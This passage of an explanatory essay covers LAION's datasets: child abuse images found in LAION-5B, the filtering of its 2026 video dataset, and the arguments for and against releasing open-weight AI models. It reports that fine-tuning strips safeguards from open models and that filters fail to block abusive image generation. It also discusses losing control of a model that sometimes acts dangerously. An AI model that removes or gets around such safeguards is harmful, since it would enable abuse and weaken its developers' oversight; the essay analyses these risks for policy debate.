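LAION saw the episode as an example of openness working. Thiel, an outsider, inspected the data, reported a fault and helped to correct it, and LAION thanked him. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do his study only because the training data were public, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI told O'Brien and Hadero that it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders can't check what it used instead.

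Thiel did not conclude that LAION had been right to publish. He told O'Brien and Hadero that if anyone was going to collect images from the whole internet for training, it "should have been confined to a research operation". He did not oppose open source, however, and wanted companies to open the data behind closed models to public audits too.

The disagreement is mainly about who should have access. Thiel needed access to the data for his audit, but LAION could in principle have given it to him and a few hundred other researchers without publishing the links to everyone. The access form for Re-LAION-5B is a step in that direction. LAION's best reply is that companies with closed datasets have not invited such audits, so in 2023 the realistic alternative to a public dataset was one that no outsider examined.

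The withdrawal also left researchers without an official copy to study for eight months, while people continued to use the models trained on the dataset. A month before the withdrawal, Birhane and colleagues had warned that closing access to the datasets behind popular models is a significant obstacle to regulating them. Audits have since resumed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in that entire dataset, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined samples or captions.

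Developers' incentives to disclose their data may matter more in the long run. LAION received the bad publicity because its data were public. A company with the same images in a private dataset would have received none. Thiel said that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become somewhat safer, but their developers disclosed less about the training data.

### From the dataset to abusive images

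Re-LAION-5B did not change the models that people had already trained on the original dataset, whereas a Linux update replaces the old software on a user's computer. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told O'Brien and Hadero. Thiel called it the most popular model for generating explicit images and estimated that people had made thousands of variants. He knew of at least five recent cases in which someone had apparently used such a model to create sexual images of schoolchildren.

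Stability AI said that it had not released that version and that it hosted only filtered ones. Thiel wanted reputable platforms to stop offering the older model, which would at least make it harder to find.

The illegal images in LAION-5B are probably a small part of the cause of this harm, though their exact contribution is uncertain. An image model can combine concepts it learned separately, so one trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abusive images without having been trained on any. Thiel acknowledges this but argues that the illegal images probably had some influence too. Thiel also notes that several appeared in the dataset repeatedly, which could lead a model to reproduce the features of particular victims.

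Researchers can't easily measure the effect. They would have to train the same model with and without the illegal images, and possessing those images is a crime. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues studied a related question using a harmless substitute. They removed photographs of children from training data and tested whether the resulting models could still draw a child wearing glasses. The best automatic filter found only 94% of the children, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions. The filtered models could still produce the picture after a few more attempts, and fine-tuning removed the remaining protection. The researchers concluded that current filters of this kind give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

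*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) is more hopeful, and cites research in which carefully selecting training data made models harder to misuse, even after fine-tuning. But Creţu and colleagues tested image generators directly, so their result is more relevant here.

If combination is the main mechanism, then LAION's decision to tag pornography but leave it in the dataset probably mattered more than the thousand or so illegal images. Stable Diffusion's developers share responsibility, because they could have used the tags to exclude the pornography and at first did not. They later trained version 2 without the images that scored highest for pornography, but other researchers still got explicit pictures from that version.

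### Safety checks for the 2026 video dataset

After the repair, LAION recommended that anyone building a dataset from the public web obtain hash lists from child-safety organisations and filter with them. Its largest release since then is LAION-BVD, a video dataset that appeared in August 2026. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 billion video links and downloaded 80 million of the videos, 97% of them from YouTube and the rest from Vimeo and Dailymotion. They applied no additional safety filters during collection because, they write, these platforms already moderate harmful content. Their paper, *LAION-BVD*, does not mention any comparison with hash lists.

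The reasoning has some merit, because YouTube checks uploads far more thoroughly than the average website, and a video it has deleted can't enter the dataset. But much of the abuse material in LAION-5B also came from large, moderated platforms. Thiel explained to Hendrix that platforms usually scan an image when someone uploads it, so they can miss anything that people posted before the scanning began or that child-safety organisations identified later. The videos in LAION-BVD go back almost two decades.

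LAION restricts the dataset to research and argues, as it did for LAION-5B, that a few companies hold most data of this kind. It publishes the links and captions openly, and research institutions that accept its terms can also get the videos. LAION can therefore no longer defend itself, as it did in 2023, by saying that it distributes only links. If YouTube later deletes an illegal video, institutions that downloaded it will still have copies.

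## Should powerful models be released openly?

Schuhmann responds to worries about misuse by arguing that most people are decent. In his interview with devmio, he suggested replacing the word "AI" with "superpowers". He argued that if only a few companies and governments had superpowers, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, but if everybody had them, the well-meaning majority could stop the few who wanted to destroy things. He told Smith that AI is less like a weapon than "a magic wand", and compared the fear of misuse with the alarm about computer viruses in the 1990s. He said viruses did not overwhelm the internet because most of its users want to keep it safe.

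Schuhmann went further in a late November 2023 podcast, Altitude Accelerator's *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman*. He said that his critics call him naive, but that the disagreement comes down to beliefs about human nature. Someone who thinks the harm from mistakes usually outweighs the lessons will put control first. Schuhmann thinks people mostly learn from mistakes and that nobody can foresee next year's risks, so he would rather make people resilient than guard against the dangers they already know about.

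### Testing the superpowers argument

The share of bad people matters less here than Schuhmann suggests. Suppose N people have a model, a fraction p of them want to do serious harm, each would do an amount of harm h, and defenders prevent a fraction s of it. Then

expected harm = N × p × h × (1 − s).

The well-meaning majority of users makes open release safer only if it helps society stop misuse. It plausibly does with online fraud, since more people with good tools can spot more scams. Defense against an engineered virus depends on vaccines and hospitals, and a million extra people with a helpful chatbot may hardly improve it. If an attack would also do very great harm, even a tiny share of malicious users is enough for disaster.

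The computer virus comparison is partly right, because the internet did survive. But ordinary users contributed mainly by installing updates from a few large companies, which is a fairly centralised defence. That defence also had serious failures, such as the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had published a fix.

Schuhmann also argues that secrecy leaves society unprepared for abilities that will arrive anyway. He correctly expected convincing photorealistic images within five years. But a developer can warn the public by demonstrating a model without publishing its weights. OpenAI's demonstration of DALL-E was enough to prompt Schuhmann to start LAION. Access to the weights helps people who want to study a model closely or build defences with it, but that is a narrower benefit than preparing society.

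### The case for limits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that open release has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far. They argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first. Nobody can undo a release. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can remove the safeguards, and they knew of no reliable way to prevent this. Users can also fine-tune a model to make it more dangerous than it was before the developer added safeguards.

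Misusing a model is also far cheaper than making one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

Seger and colleagues also used a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to examine whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. One factor is what attackers could get without publication. Attackers can often find a flaw in ordinary software themselves, so disclosing it tells them little and lets the maintainers fix it. Few attackers could build a powerful model, so publishing one helps them more. The other factors are how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and whether it will reach everyone who needs it. These factors mostly favor publication less for AI than for software, because researchers don't understand well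 how models work internally and often find only partial fixes. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, since the balance differs between models and uses.

Their third argument is that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways:

| Purpose of openness | Alternative to full release | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | Selected auditors, rewards for finding faults | The developer may choose friendly auditors |
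| Safety research | Special research interfaces, downloads for vetted groups | Downloads can leak; interfaces may hide too much |
| New products | Access through an interface, with identity checks | The developer can still withdraw access |
| Shared control | Democratic oversight of major decisions | The institutions mostly don't exist yet |

When OpenAI offered rewards for finding faults in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. This could mean that outsiders add less than LAION supposes, or that they can't find much when they only have a chat window. Schuhmann would probably favor the second explanation. He told Altitude Accelerator that he doubted any company's safety team was better than all the experts in the scientific community.

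### How much risk does a release add?

The main reply to Seger and colleagues is that a model's ability to do something harmful does not show that releasing it makes the world more dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Biological information from a chatbot adds little if it is also on Wikipedia. They ask anyone who warns of a danger to take six steps:

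1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which by their assessment gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. (Their co-authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release.)

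They worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, since open models can produce pictures of a particular person and are much easier to use than Photoshop. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. But this second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

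The result also depends on the baseline. If each new open model is slightly better at hacking than the last, each adds little risk compared with its predecessor and passes the test, but the total increase after ten releases could be large. To measure that total, a developer would have to compare the new model with a world that had no open models of this kind, which nobody can observe.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion closer to LAION's in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They consider the inability to recall a model a real disadvantage but think the benefits are greater overall. They point out that closed models leak, that users get around their safeguards too, and that access to materials and laboratories is a bigger obstacle to building weapons than access to information. They also expected attackers to lose interest in old open models as better,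 monitored ones appeared. This offers little reassurance because developers keep publishing new open models.

Their treatment of hacking is outdated. In May 2024 they wrote that there was no evidence AI could discover previously unknown software flaws. That November, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found one in SQLite, a widely used database program.

### Losing control of the AI itself

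A person using a model to attack a hospital is a different problem from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Kapoor and colleagues do not analyze the second problem. Schuhmann told Smith that he worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and large monopolies.

His superpowers argument is about misuse. LAION's claims about finding faults, verifying results and preparing for risks are more relevant to loss of control, because researchers might detect a model's bad tendencies before it becomes dangerous. LAION's claim about spreading power concerns a third danger, that a company or government keeps control of a powerful AI and uses it against everyone else.

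Eiras and colleagues make LAION's case on the last two dangers in more detail. They argue that openness lets more scientists work on making AI follow its makers' intentions, helps people notice sooner when it doesn't, and lets the public use open systems to monitor closed ones. They doubt that anyone could contain a very capable AI that nobody had learned to control, so publishing it would make little difference. They also argue that if developers do learn to control such an AI, open release stops any one developer from gaining unmatched power.

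This argument skips the case in between, where a model usually obeys but sometimes behaves dangerously. The developer of a closed model could notice the problem and switch off access for everyone. With an open model, the developer could only ask people to stop using it. Schuhmann told Altitude Accelerator that everyone should have the right to an assistant that runs on their own hardware and follows their own values. That would protect people from a company's hidden motives, but it would not prevent misuse, because the assistant would also follow a malicious owner's values.

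### How far behind are open models?

The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more time defenders have to prepare for each new ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

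A few months can matter a lot at the current pace. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that had stronger defences than earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. The two GPT-6 models broke in on every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models are closed, and the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do. But the same test would be realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one with similar skill should appear in the first half of 2027.

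In the meantime, companies and governments can use the closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses. This is an argument for delaying open release, contrary to LAION's view that early public access is the best preparation. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, seems to think there is no time to spare. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that the progress of leading models changes the risks for all organisations.

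A short lag also weakens the worry about monopoly. If anyone can download last spring's best model, a few companies control only the newest abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the general lag at 4.4 months, based on how long a task, measured in the time it takes a skilled person, a model can complete half the time. For closed models, that length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a factor of

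2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

The best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability.

Restrictions in one country might not achieve much. Schuhmann argued in 2023 that China and Russia would not slow down if the West did. Mozilla, which favours open source, reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Governments have begun to test such models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American assessment of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One test measured how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

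### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safeguards that developers add at the end of training are easy to remove, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To simulate an attack, it fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a search engine.

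Filtering may work less well against hacking, which depends more on general skill than on specialised facts. A model that has never read about a particular pathogen can't easily deduce the details, but a model that programs well already knows much of what hacking requires. Image generators seem to pose a similar problem, since they can combine harmless concepts into abusive pictures.

### Which safety research needs open weights?

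According to Seger and colleagues, researchers who measure what a model can do often need only an interface to it. Those who want to change its behaviour have to fine-tune it, which some interfaces allow. Those who study its internal workings need nearly full access to it. In 2023, lack of access to the largest models was not yet holding this last group back, because their methods did not work on models that large. Many outside researchers also lacked the computers to run them.

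Open models have nevertheless contributed a good deal. Eiras and colleagues credit them with an important part in developing direct preference optimisation, which takes less computing power than earlier ways of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers also used open models to show that fine-tuning can strengthen safeguards or remove them. This is useful to know before deciding whether to publish a model, and would have been hard to establish if every developer had kept its weights private.

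Some of this work requires more than a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that testing whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data requires access to both the model and the data. Copies of a model from different points in its training have also made many studies possible. The developer of a closed model can use all of these materials in its own research, but outsiders have only what it chooses to share.

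*Deep Ignorance* also depended on more than weights, since the team had to control the training data to learn what filtering does. Here LAION's case for fully open models is stronger than the case for open weights alone. But few developers release fully open models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Exceptions outside this group include a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Still, most people who download a well-known open model can modify and misuse it but can't reproduce the process its developer used to make it.
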